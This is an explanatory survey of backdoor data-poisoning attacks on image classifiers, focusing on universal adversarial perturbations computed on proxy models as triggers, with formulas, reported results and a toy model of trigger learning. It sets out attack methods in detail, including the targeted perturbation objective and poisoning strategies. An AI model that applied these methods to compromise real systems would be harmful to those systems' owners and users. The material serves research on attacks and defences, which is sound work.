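# Universal adversarial perturbations as backdoor triggers, and the proxy models used to make them

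## Backdoors planted through training data

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model give an answer the attacker chose beforehand whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, while the model behaves as its owner expects on ordinary inputs. In image classification, the setting for most of the research discussed here, that answer is a class label known as the target class. An attacker can plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding doctored examples to the data that somebody else will use to train a model (the victim model). The trigger can be as crude as a sticker. It can also be a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), a single faint pattern that makes an already trained classifier get most images wrong when added to them. An attacker can compute a UAP in advance and then reuse it as a trigger.

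Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets* that a backdoor can leave a model's accuracy on normal inputs almost unchanged. They trained networks to read handwritten digits and marked some training images with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, the networks gave the false answer on at least 99.91% of marked test images, while their error on unmarked images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. An owner who tests such a network only on unmarked images has no reason to suspect it. A backdoored street-sign detector misclassified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a sticker the size of a Post-it note.

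The attacker in those experiments was a dishonest contractor who trained the model and could adjust the learning rate as well as the data. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a weaker attacker, who can only add images to the training data and doesn't know the victim's model or the rest of its data. Adding 57 photographs of faces wearing the same purple sunglasses to a collection of about 600,000 made a face-recognition model identify over 90% of test faces wearing those sunglasses as the target person. Most later work on poisoning also assumes this weaker attacker, who has no control over the training itself.

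### Poisoning, training, activation

*Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The attacker picks $P$ images from a training set $D$ of $N$ labelled images, with $P$ much smaller than $N$. A function $T(x, t)$ adds trigger $t$ to image $x$. Each chosen example $(x_i, y_i)$ becomes $(T(x_i, t), k)$, where $k$ is the target class, and these altered examples form the poisoning set $\mathcal{P}$.

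Next the victim trains on the mixture. Training means searching for the parameters $\Theta$ of the classifier $f$ that make the total loss small:

$$\min_{\Theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(f(x;\Theta), y) \; + \sum_{(x',k)\in \mathcal{P}} L(f(x';\Theta), k)$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the label in the data. The victim does nothing unusual at this step. The poisoned examples lower the loss in the same way as all the others, by being fitted. (Li and colleagues print the formula with each sum divided by its own number of examples. Taken literally, that would make 500 poisons count for as much as 50,000 clean images, and a victim who cannot tell the two apart has no way to weight them so. The plain sum follows Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*.)

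Finally, once the model is in use, the attacker takes any image, applies $T$ to it, and submits the result.

Two numbers describe how well this has worked. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from outside the target class that the victim model assigns to the target class. If $M'$ test images have a true class other than $k$, then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{M'}\sum_{i=1}^{M'} \mathbb{1}\left[f(T(x_i,t);\Theta) = k\right]$$

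where the bracket counts 1 when the equation inside it holds and 0 when it does not. The formula leaves out images of the target class because any competent model would put them there anyway. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes of equal size, a perfect classifier with no backdoor at all would otherwise start with a "success rate" of 10%.

Benign accuracy is the victim model's accuracy on all $M$ test images without the trigger:

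$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i;\Theta) = y_i\right]$$

The attacker wants the backdoored model's accuracy on clean inputs to match that of the same kind of model trained on clean data, since a visible drop would give the victim a reason to investigate.

ASR figures from different papers are not always comparable. Chen and colleagues, for instance, counted a prediction only when the model gave it a probability above 0.85, which is a stricter test than the formula. A high ASR also does not prove that the poisoning caused the errors. A small patch should have little effect on a clean model, but a UAP is designed to make clean models misclassify, so part of its success may not depend on poisoned data. The proper baseline is therefore the ASR of the same trigger on a victim model trained only on clean data. Liao and colleagues noted in 2018 that their computed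 perturbation could cause the intended error without any poisoning if they let it grow very large.

### Two triggers that need no model

The oldest triggers need no proxy model, because the attacker picks a pattern without computing anything on a model. For a BadNets trigger, the attacker overwrites a small block of pixels. Later researchers used different blocks under the same name, so "BadNets" in a table of results can refer to different triggers. Li and colleagues used a 2×2 patch in their CIFAR experiments, which covers 4 of the 1,024 pixels in each image. The attacker applies the trigger pattern $t$ to an image $x$ by computing $T(x,t) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t$, where the mask $m$ equals 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

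Blended, which comes from Chen and colleagues, spreads the trigger over the whole image instead:

$$T(x,t) = \lambda t + (1-\lambda)x$$

The trigger $t$ is a picture. Chen and colleagues tried a Hello Kitty drawing and a field of random noise. The blend ratio $\lambda$ sets how strongly the trigger shows through, and Li and colleagues fixed it at 0.15. A pixel with brightness 200 in the photograph and 40 in the trigger becomes 0.15 × 40 + 0.85 × 200 = 176. At this setting, a pixel can move by up to 38 of its 255 levels, but Li and colleagues limited their own computed triggers to a perturbation budget ε (the largest change to any pixel value) of 8/255, or 8 levels.

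Chen and colleagues blended the trigger pattern faintly into the training images, which a person might inspect. They blended it more strongly into the test images because the attack succeeded more often at higher blend ratios.

BadNets, Blended and UAP triggers are all input-agnostic, meaning that $t$ is the same for every image. The UAP trigger has the simplest $T$, $T(x,t) = x + t$, but unlike the other two, its $t$ has to be computed on a trained model. Some other attacks use a generative network to generate a new trigger for each image.

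### Dirty labels and clean labels

In the procedure above, every poisoned example receives the label $k$, whatever the image shows. For example, a photograph of a frog with a patch in the corner is added to the training set with the label "bird". This is called dirty-label poisoning. It works because thousands of other frogs are labeled "frog", so only the patch explains why this one is labeled "bird".

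The odd label also makes the attack easier to detect. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested this in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. They trained an ordinary classifier on 1,024 clean images, ran it on a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, and inspected the images with the highest loss first. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the first 300 or so, and they were plainly mislabelled.

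Clean-label poisoning avoids this by changing only images that already belong to the target class. The attacker puts the patch on images of birds, and the label "bird" stays correct. But the model can recognise the bird from its clean features, the parts of the image that indicate its true class, so it has little need to use the patch in the corner. When Turner and colleagues tried this with a plain patch and poisoned 25% of the images, only one of the possible target classes reached an ASR above 50%.

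To fix this, they slightly degraded the clean features before adding the patch. They either blended the bird toward another class with a generative network or added a small perturbation that raised the loss of a separate, already trained classifier. The image still looked like a bird to a person but was hard for a model to classify, so the model relied on the patch. The attacker therefore already uses a second model here, but only to alter the images, and the trigger is still a fixed patch.

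Clean-label attacks remain harder to carry out. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) says that earlier ones needed a higher poisoning rate and had a lower success rate. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) still sorts the literature into these two families, but it describes clean-label attacks as using a trigger engineered to alter the model's features. That is narrower than the usual definition, which also covers the plain patch on correctly labelled birds, even though that attack worked poorly.

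### What a poisoning rate leaves out

The 25% figure can only refer to the target class, not the whole training set. The set held 50,000 images, 5,000 in each class, so a quarter of it would be 12,500 images, more than the target class contains. A quarter of the target class is 1,250 images, or 2.5% of the set.

Poisoning rate usually means poisoned examples as a share of the whole training set, which makes clean-label attacks look smaller than they are. On CIFAR-10, 500 clean-label poisons are 1% of the training set but 10% of the target class. CIFAR-100 also has 50,000 training images, but they are split among a hundred classes, so each class has only 500. Li and colleagues used 500 poisons in their clean-label experiment on CIFAR-100, so their 1% poisoning rate covered every image in the target class.

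Dirty-label rates can mislead in the same way. Chen and colleagues used 57 sunglasses photographs as poisons, about 0.01% of 600,000 images. But those images show 1,283 people, an average of fewer than 470 each. Unless the target person had far more photographs than most, the poisons made up about a tenth of the images under that person's name. The result is still impressive, but any percentage should be reported with the number of poisons and the size of the target class.

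### Three meanings of "universal"

The word "universal" causes trouble of its own, because papers on backdoors use it for three unrelated properties.

The word "universal" in "universal adversarial perturbation" (UAP) refers to inputs. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who introduced these perturbations, computed a single pattern that causes a model to misclassify most images from a given domain into any wrong class. A backdoor attacker wants a pattern that sends all images to the target class, and "UAP" in this setting means that targeted version.

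Liao and colleagues started from the same idea but narrowed it to one source class. Their algorithm goes through the images of a class $c$ and builds a single perturbation that pushes them toward the target class. They tested it mainly on German traffic signs, using five pairs of classes out of 43. In one pair, the source class was the 60 km/h speed limit and the target was the 120 km/h limit. The perturbation is universal only in the sense that the same one is used for every 60 km/h sign. A high success rate on such a pair doesn't show what the perturbation would do to signs from other classes, such as a yield sign.

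*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) uses "universal" in a different sense. Its attack is many-to-many, meaning that the attacker can send any image to any target class chosen at test time, whereas ordinary backdoors are many-to-one and send any image to a single class fixed in advance. The trigger has to encode the chosen class, so each class needs its own pattern. The attack gives each class a 30-bit code, derived from the features of a publicly available model so that similar classes get similar codes, and prints it as a black-and-white grid in the corner of the image. On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, 2,000 poisons (two per class, 0.16% of the set) gave an ASR of 80.1%, compared with 0.1% for the same number of poisons using a random patch for each class. These ASRs are averages over all 1,000 target classes, so they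 measure something different from the ASR of an attack with one target.

*IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still uses "universal" to mean control over all the classes. It presents an "imperceptible universal backdoor attack" with an ASR of up to 91.3% on ImageNet-1K, also at 0.16% poisoning. Each target class has its own trigger, though a reader could easily take this for work on UAPs because the triggers are invisible computed perturbations.

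### What the attacker knows

The remaining differences between experiments are in what they assume about the attacker. Liao and colleagues distinguished four cases, in which the attacker knows the victim's data, its model, both or neither.

| Victim's data | Victim's model | What the attacker can work with |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | The victim's images and the model itself, or a copy of its design |
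| Known | Unknown | A model of some other design, trained on the victim's images |
| Unknown | Known | The victim's model or design, with images from elsewhere |
| Unknown | Unknown | A model trained on similar images, or a public one adapted to the task |

An attacker who "knows the model" may hold the very model that the victim is updating, but if the victim is training from scratch, the attacker can know at most the architecture (the plan of the network's layers), because the parameters do not exist yet. Turner and colleagues assumed in their main experiments that the attacker knows the architecture and training procedure and can draw on the same kind of data. Schneider and colleagues gave the attacker the labelled dataset but not the model. "Unknown data" can also be only a mild restriction. When Liao and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew neither the data nor the model, they took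 the attacker's traffic signs from a held-out part of the same collection.

An attacker needs a trained model to compute a trigger, but the victim model usually does not exist until after the poisoning. The attacker therefore computes the trigger on a proxy model, often called a surrogate model, and relies on the victim model to respond to it in a similar way.

Li and colleagues object that UAP triggers, unlike a fixed patch, typically require a clean proxy model trained on the victim's entire training set. An attacker who controls only one of the many sources from which a victim gathers images does not have that full set. In their preliminary CIFAR-10 tests, Li and colleagues nevertheless gave the proxy model full access to the training data, but warned that a real attacker would not have it. They attributed the UAP trigger's relatively good results with few poisoned images to this access.

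## Computing a universal perturbation to serve as the trigger

The method for turning a proxy model into a trigger grew out of research that had nothing to do with poisoning. Researchers could already compute a perturbation that fooled a classifier on one image, but they had to start again for every new image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one vector $v$ that would work on nearly all of them. It had to satisfy two conditions:

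$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_x\left[\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\right] \ge 1-\tau$$

Here $\hat{k}(x)$ is the label the classifier gives to image $x$, $\xi$ limits the size of the perturbation, and $\tau$ is the maximum share of images that may keep their label. The subscript $p$ sets how to measure size. With $p=\infty$, size means the largest change to any pixel value, so $\xi$ is the perturbation budget ε.

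The algorithm starts with $v=0$ and goes through a set of images one at a time. If the classifier still gives an image its original label when $v$ is added, the algorithm computes the smallest extra step that moves the image across the decision boundary, where the label changes. It adds that step to $v$, then shrinks $v$ if it exceeds the size limit. The algorithm stops when $v$ changes the labels of enough images, which takes several passes through the set.

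Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran this algorithm on 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class, and limited the change in each pixel value to 10 of the 255 brightness levels. Across six networks of the time, the perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 images that the algorithm had not used. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the test images.

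These figures count any change of label. On GoogLeNet, most images ended up in a few "dominant" classes, although the algorithm was not designed to favor any class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that these classes occupy large regions of the space of possible images. If so, some target classes should be easier to reach than others.

### The targeted version

To compute a backdoor trigger, the attacker replaces "any wrong label" with the target class $k$ and looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

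$$\delta^{*} = \underset{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}{\arg\min} \; \sum_{x \in D'} L(f(x+\delta),\, k)$$

where $f$ is a clean proxy model and $D'$ is the set of images the attacker holds. Li and colleagues write the objective in this form for one publicly available model, and it stays the same for any other. $L$ is the ordinary classification loss, except that the label is $k$ for every image, whatever the image shows.

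The formula resembles the one for training, except that the attacker adjusts the perturbation $\delta$ to the images and keeps the model's parameters fixed. The same $\delta$ appears in every term of the sum, so a change that helps with one image but hurts with many others makes the total worse. Without the sum, the attacker would get an ordinary adversarial perturbation for a single image.

The attacker also has to choose the images in $D'$. Using images from all classes should give a trigger that works on all classes. The problem is easier if the images all come from one source class, as in Liao and colleagues' work with traffic signs, but the resulting trigger may or may not work on other classes.

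### One step of the computation

No formula gives $\delta^{*}$ directly for a deep network, so the attacker approaches it in small steps. A common version draws a small random batch $B$ of images and repeats the following update:

$$g = \sum_{x \in B} \nabla_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta),\, k), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(\delta - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big)$$

The gradient $g$ contains one number for every pixel value. Slightly increasing $\delta$ at a given position would raise the loss if the number there is positive and lower it if the number is negative. Any software that can train the proxy model can compute $g$, since training uses the same kind of gradient, taken with respect to the parameters instead of $\delta$.

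The minus sign makes $\delta$ move in the direction that lowers the loss toward class $k$. The function $\mathrm{sign}(g)$ keeps only the sign of each number in $g$, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly the step size $\alpha$. This suits a budget that limits only the largest change, because an attacker who may change one pixel value by 8 levels may also change all the others by 8 levels.

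*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the signed step for attacks on single images. Its "fast gradient sign method" takes one step of size ε that raises the loss on the true label. Computing a UAP takes many smaller steps that lower the loss on the target label.

The projection $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ returns $\delta$ to the nearest point within the budget. If the budget limits the largest change, the projection clips each entry of $\delta$ to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $+\epsilon$. For example, with a budget of 8 levels and a step size of 2, an entry at +7 that moves up becomes +9, and the projection sets it back to +8. If the attacker instead limits the overall length of $\delta$ (the $\ell_2$ norm), the projection shrinks all entries by the same factor. Pixel values in the finished image must also stay between 0 and 255, so a white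 pixel cannot become brighter.

Adding up the gradients over the batch makes the perturbation universal. If a brighter pixel would help on half the images and a darker one on the other half, their contributions roughly cancel. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an image to which the proxy already assigns class $k$ with 99% probability adds almost nothing to $g$. This is because the gradient with respect to the model's score for class $j$ is $p_j - 1$ if $j$ is the target class and $p_j$ otherwise, where $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to class $j$. The original algorithm did something similar but cruder, skipping images on which $v$ already fooled the model.

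### Why one perturbation can serve many images

A linear classifier with two classes shows most clearly how this is possible. It computes a score $s(x) = w^\top x + b$ and chooses the target class if the score is above zero. Adding $\delta$ gives

$$s(x+\delta) = s(x) + w^\top \delta$$

The last term doesn't contain $x$, so the perturbation shifts the score of every image by the same amount. The attacker gets the largest shift within the budget by matching the sign of every weight, $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which gives

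$$w^\top \delta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 pixel values. Put these on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01. The sum of their sizes is then 30.72, and a budget of 8/255 shifts the score by 30.72 × 8/255, or about 0.96. An image with a score of −0.5 moves into the target class, while an image with a score of −3 moves just as far and stays outside it. (Clipping at black and white makes the shift a little smaller for some images.)

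The shift is large because thousands of tiny changes all push the score in the same direction. If all the weights had a size of 0.01 and the attacker chose the signs in $\delta$ at random, the changes would mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift of about 0.017. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that, with $n$ pixel values and an average weight size of $m$, the score can grow by $\epsilon m n$, which increases with $n$ even though $\epsilon$, the limit on each pixel's change, stays fixed.

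They tested the idea on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. A perturbation of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale raised the error rate to 99%. To fool the model on both digits, they had to add the pattern to one digit and subtract it from the other. A single fixed $\delta$ could turn 3s into 7s, but it would also make the model classify the 7s more strongly as 7s. This is a serious limitation for an attacker who wants errors on both digits, but it doesn't hinder a backdoor attacker who wants every image classified as a 7.

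*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this linear account as the generally accepted one at the time. The account needs changes before it applies to deep networks, and even linear models are more complicated to attack when there are more than two classes. To send an image to class $k$, the attacker has to raise the score of $k$ above the score of every rival $j$. Each of these margins has its own weights, $w_k - w_j$, so the best perturbation against "cat" may work poorly against "truck". Goodfellow and colleagues note that a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weight vectors of all the classes. On CIFAR-10, the attacker has to compromise among nine rivals.

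Deep networks add another difficulty. Near any given image, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear classifier, but the weights $w$ of this local approximation change from image to image. If these weight vectors had nothing in common, a universal perturbation would work no better than random noise.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how similar the directions to the decision boundary were across images. For each image in their test set, they computed the smallest perturbation that changed the label given by CaffeNet, another of their six networks. This perturbation points to the nearest part of the boundary. They scaled these vectors to equal length and made them the columns of a matrix. For a linear classifier with two classes, all the columns would lie along one line, so the matrix would have rank 1. The singular values of the matrix, which measure how much each successive direction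 contributes, would fall slowly if the directions were unrelated. CaffeNet's fell quickly, so a small set of directions accounted for most of the variation in the direction to the boundary near natural images.

To test whether these shared directions helped fool the network, they drew a random combination of the 100 most important ones. Adding it changed the label of nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for an entirely random vector of the same length and 85% for the computed universal perturbation. A deep network therefore has something like the linear classifier's $w$, but spread over many directions, and an attacker still has to search among them for a good one.

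Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also got a different perturbation for the same network when they shuffled the images and ran the algorithm again. Five such perturbations were almost perpendicular to one another, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1. An attacker can therefore compute many different triggers from one proxy model.

### From test-time attack to trigger

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) calls a universal perturbation a "ghost" backdoor because it also works on a model that nobody has tampered with. According to the survey, an attacker can plant any pattern as a backdoor trigger, whereas the model determines what a universal perturbation looks like. Planted triggers also usually succeed more often, especially when the attacker wants the model to predict a particular class. An attacker who poisons the training data with a universal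 perturbation gives up the free choice of pattern in the hope that the victim model will learn the trigger more easily. Li and colleagues cite Xia and colleagues (2023), who similarly argue that strengthening an existing flaw in a model is easier than implanting a new one.

Liao and colleagues had tried this in 2018, under the name "targeted adaptive perturbation mask". They kept the structure of the original algorithm but replaced the step to the nearest boundary with a step toward the boundary of the target class. For an image of class $c$, let $f_c$ and $f_k$ be the proxy model's scores for the true class and the target class. The step is

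$$r = \frac{|f_k - f_c|}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w, \qquad w = \nabla f_k - \nabla f_c$$

which is the shortest route to the boundary if the network is linear near the image. (The pseudocode printed by Liao and colleagues omits the final $w$, without which the step has a length but no direction.) They did not require the perturbation to reach the target class by itself. Bringing the images closer to the boundary was enough, because the victim's training on relabelled images would do the rest. This allowed them to keep the budget small, at 10 levels in their main experiments.

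For comparison, they used a fixed pattern that brightened one pixel in every small square by 10 levels. Averaged over the five pairs of traffic signs, the computed trigger had an ASR above 90% in most of their experiments, and the fixed pattern stayed below 90% in all of them. Some of this advantage may come from changing more of the image. In the example they show, the fixed pattern brightens only one pixel in four, while the computed trigger can brighten or darken every pixel.

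Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, took a different route. They built on an earlier "Trojaning" attack, which designs a trigger to excite particular neurons inside the network but produces very conspicuous patterns. In the last layer before the output, they picked the neuron with the largest weight toward the target class. They then started from random noise $\delta_0$ and adjusted it to minimise

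$$\theta\,\|A(\delta) - c\,A(\delta_0)\|_2 + \lambda\,\|\delta\|_p$$

where $A(\delta)$ is the activation of the chosen neuron when the network receives the pattern $\delta$. The first term pulls the activation toward $c$ times its starting value, with $c = 10$. The second term keeps the pattern small. The two terms work against each other, so the optimisation first concentrates on the neuron and later, with a much smaller $\theta$, on shrinking the pattern. Li, Xue and colleagues tried three measures of size: the overall length of the pattern ($\ell_2$), the number of pixels it changes ($\ell_0$) and its largest change ($\ell_\infty$).

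The resulting trigger is the same for every input, but it isn't quite a UAP as defined by the objective above. The attacker computes it without using any photographs, so it isn't guaranteed to excite the neuron when added to one. The attacker also doesn't need a proxy model in this experiment, because they compute the trigger on an existing clean network and then retrain that same network on poisoned data.

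On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, every $\ell_2$ trigger that Li, Xue and colleagues tested had an ASR above 90%. On German traffic signs, the ASR passed 80% only when the trigger's length exceeded 9. The network learned the $\ell_0$ triggers in a few passes over the data, compared with more than ten for the $\ell_2$ triggers, but the $\ell_0$ triggers were easier to see. Li, Xue and colleagues credited the success to the excited neuron, because its average activation was high when they added the trigger to 10,000 test images. However, they measured this only after the networks had been retrained and backdoored. Retraining on triggered images labelled "bird" could raise the activity of a neuron linked to "bird" whatever the trigger looked like, so the measurement cannot separate the effect of the trigger's design from the effect of the poisoning.

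Later papers often refer to a trigger called TUAP, short for targeted universal adversarial perturbation. *Silent Killer* (Lederer, Maimon and Rokach, 2023) and *Hide and Seek* (2022), a study of how well backdoor attacks escape notice, both attribute it to *AdvDoor* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2021). *Hide and Seek* examines TUAP alongside the two masks of Liao and colleagues. Liao and colleagues had already used the same idea three years before *AdvDoor*, computing a perturbation toward a chosen class and training a victim model on it.

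According to Lederer and colleagues, AdvDoor's attacker uses a proxy model to compute a perturbation that causes images of a source class to be classified as the target class, then adds it to images of the source class and changes their labels. Zhang and colleagues report an attack success rate of around 98% for AdvDoor and present it mainly as a way to evade detectors that catch patch triggers. Lederer and colleagues computed the triggers for Silent Killer with a loop of signed steps like the one above, but left the labels of the poisoned images correct.

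### A computed patch for videos

Before AdvDoor, *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2020) had already combined a computed trigger with correct labels, to poison networks that recognise human actions in video clips. Zhao and colleagues first tried the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, with 30% of the target class poisoned and a fixed patch covering 1% of the image. Its ASR was 78.2% on CIFAR-10 and 43.7% on CIFAR-100, but only 1.1% on UCF-101, a collection of clips showing 101 kinds of action. Zhao and colleagues attributed the drop to the combination of video's extra input dimensions, larger frames, few examples per class, and correct labels.

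The attacker knows the victim model's architecture and has access to the training data, but not to other details of the training. The proxy model therefore has the same architecture and is trained on the same clips before any poisoning. This is close to the best position for an attacker who does not control the training.

The trigger is a square patch in the bottom right corner. The attacker applies it with a mask, like a BadNets patch, but computes the pattern instead of choosing it. The attacker starts with random pixels in the patch, labels clips from all the non-target classes as the target class, and updates the pixels with signed steps that lower the proxy's loss, as in the update rule above. Zhao and colleagues took 2,000 steps, using ten random clips in each. The mask limits the patch's area, but no small ε limits how far its pixels may change, so the result is a clearly visible coloured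 square.

Like Turner and colleagues, they weakened the clean features of the poisoned examples before adding the patch. They did this with a separate perturbation of up to 16 levels for each clip, and tried two versions. The "uniform" version pushes the proxy model's output toward equal probabilities for all classes. Despite its name, the "targeted" version raises the loss on the clip's true class without specifying another class. Both versions make the clip harder for the proxy to recognise.

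The attacker chose "ApplyEyeMakeup" as the target class and poisoned 30 of that class's 101 training clips, or about 0.3% of the whole training set. The computed patch, 20 × 20 pixels in a 224 × 224 frame, had an ASR of 82.2% on the I3D network, compared with 1.1% for the attack of Turner and colleagues. With nine other target classes, its ASR was between 70.2% and 91.3%, while that of the earlier attack never exceeded 3.8%. Accuracy on clean clips did not drop noticeably.

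Zhao and colleagues also tested the patch and the added perturbation separately, on UCF-101 and on a second collection of action clips called HMDB-51:

| Patch | Clips | ASR, no added perturbation | ASR, "targeted" perturbation | ASR, uniform perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | UCF-101 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed | HMDB-51 | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Random | UCF-101 | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
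| Random | HMDB-51 | 0.0% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Computed | UCF-101 | 61.1% | 82.2% | 76.9% |
| Computed | HMDB-51 | 69.2% | 81.0% | 81.7% |

The computed patch accounts for most of the attack's success. Weakening the clean features adds 12 to 21 percentage points, but only for a patch that already succeeds without that step.

Zhao and colleagues' tables omit the patch's success rate without poisoning. The attacker optimised the patch on a clean network with the same architecture as the victim's, so we cannot tell how much of the 61.1% came from the poisoned clips. Lederer and colleagues plotted this baseline for their own triggers.

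The attack's success also depends on the size of the patch, changes to the training clips, and the type of input the network uses. A smaller patch of 16 × 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the frame, had an ASR of 61.2%, and one of 28 × 28 pixels had an ASR of 93.7%. Random cropping and similar changes to the training clips lowered the ASR to 56.3%. Some video networks also use optical flow, which records how things move between frames. With 70% of the target class poisoned, the ASR was 68.5% on a network that used the colour frames and 15.2% on one that used the flow calculated from the same poisoned clips. The attacker had computed the patch for colour frames, and converting them to flow removed most of its effect.

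The ASR stayed above 60% when the attacker poisoned between 20% and 70% of the target class's training clips, but fell sharply at higher rates, almost to zero at 100%. This is surprising because at 100% every training clip of the class carries the patch. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the victim model then learns the class from some other feature that stands out more than the patch. That feature may be the added perturbation, which is present in every poisoned clip but not in the triggered test clips. They think the patch works because it resembles features that a clean-trained network already uses to recognise the target class, and that the victim model needs enough clean clips to learn those features too.

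## What the victim model learns from poisoned images

The competition from other features that Zhao and colleagues suspected affects any trigger. A toy model with two features shows how this competition works and why mislabeled poisons have such an advantage.

### A model with one clean feature and one trigger feature

Suppose there are only two classes, "bird" (the target class) and "frog". Each image has a clean feature $c$, which is +1 for birds and −1 for frogs, and a trigger feature $t$, which is 1 if the image carries the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. A logistic model multiplies each feature by a weight and turns the total into a probability:

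$$s = a\,c + b\,t, \qquad \Pr(\text{bird}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

For an image labelled "bird", the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives to that label. The gradient has one component for each weight:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -(1-p)\,c, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -(1-p)\,t$$

A training step of size $\eta$ therefore raises $b$ by $\eta(1-p)t$. Images without the trigger have $t=0$ and leave $b$ unchanged. Each poisoned image raises $b$, but the increase shrinks as the model assigns a higher probability to the label. With more than two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the same factor $1-p$ applies to the weight that connects the trigger to the target class.

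Now suppose the model has learned $a = 2.94$ from clean images, so it assigns 95% probability to the correct label for every bird and every frog. A dirty-label poison, a frog with the trigger and the label "bird", has $p = 0.05$ and raises $b$ by $0.95\eta$. This is 19 times as much as a clean-label poison, a bird with the trigger, which has $p = 0.95$ and raises $b$ by $0.05\eta$.

The gap grows as training goes on. To turn a frog into a "bird" at test time, the trigger needs $b > 2.94$, since only then is the score $-2.94 + b$ above zero. When $b$ reaches that value, a mislabelled frog still pushes with a strength of 0.5. A correctly labelled bird has a score of 5.89 by then, so its push has fallen to 0.0028, about 180 times less. If $a$ stays fixed and the steps are small, the number of steps that $P$ poisons need to bring $b$ from 0 to $B$ is roughly

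$$\frac{1}{\eta P}\left[\,B + e^{s_0}\left(e^{B}-1\right)\right]$$

where $s_0$ is a poison's score before the model has learned anything about the trigger. The bracket comes to 3.9 for dirty-label poisons and 345 for clean-label ones, so the clean-label attacker needs about 89 times as many steps, or 89 times as many poisons.

The toy model also explains why benign accuracy stays high. A mislabelled frog lowers $a$ by $0.95\eta$, because it is evidence against the clean feature. But each clean image raises $a$ by $0.05\eta$, so 19 clean images offset one poisoned image. A training set usually has far more than 19 clean images per poisoned image.

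The ratio of 19 assumes that the model has already learned the clean feature. At the start of training, both weights are near zero, $p$ is about 0.5 for every image, and both kinds of poison raise the trigger's weight at the same rate. A clean-label attacker therefore benefits if the model learns the trigger early. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found that in most cases the loss on poisoned images falls much faster than the loss on clean ones, and faster still with more poisons or a stronger trigger. This is consistent with all the poisons raising the same weight. But the loss on a clean-label poison can also fall because the model recognises the bird.

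A better test is to choose poisons with different values of $1-p$ and compare the results. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2025) ran nearly this test for clean-label attacks. They sorted the CIFAR-10 images of the target class by the length of the difference between a model's predicted probabilities and the correct label. With two classes, this length is proportional to $1-p$. They then poisoned 10% of the class with a trigger of faint stripes, and the ASR was higher when they chose harder images.

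They also developed a measure of difficulty that does not require a model trained on the victim's data. It uses a public pre-trained model and counts an image as hard if its features are far from those of the other images in its class. They tried this measure on Narcissus, a clean-label attack that computes its trigger on a clean proxy model. With 25 poisons, Narcissus had an ASR of 13.06% when it poisoned easy images, 56.16% when it poisoned randomly chosen ones and 89.65% when it poisoned hard ones, a difference too large for the trigger pattern to explain.

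Choosing hard images to poison isn't always enough to make the attack succeed, though. With a BadNets patch on 10% of the target class, it raised the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 45.01% to 91.68%. On German traffic signs, the same method raised the ASR only from 5.80% to 10.91%.

### Strengthening a flaw that is already there

In the toy model so far, the trigger has been new to the victim. According to Li and colleagues, Xia and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen a flaw the victim already has, such as the one a UAP exploits. But when the victim trains from scratch, the flaw at first exists only in the proxy, and the attacker is betting that ordinary training will reproduce it in the victim.

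In the toy model, a trigger of this kind does two things. It sets $t = 1$, and it also moves the clean feature toward "bird" by some amount $u$:

$$s = a\,(c+u) + b\,t$$

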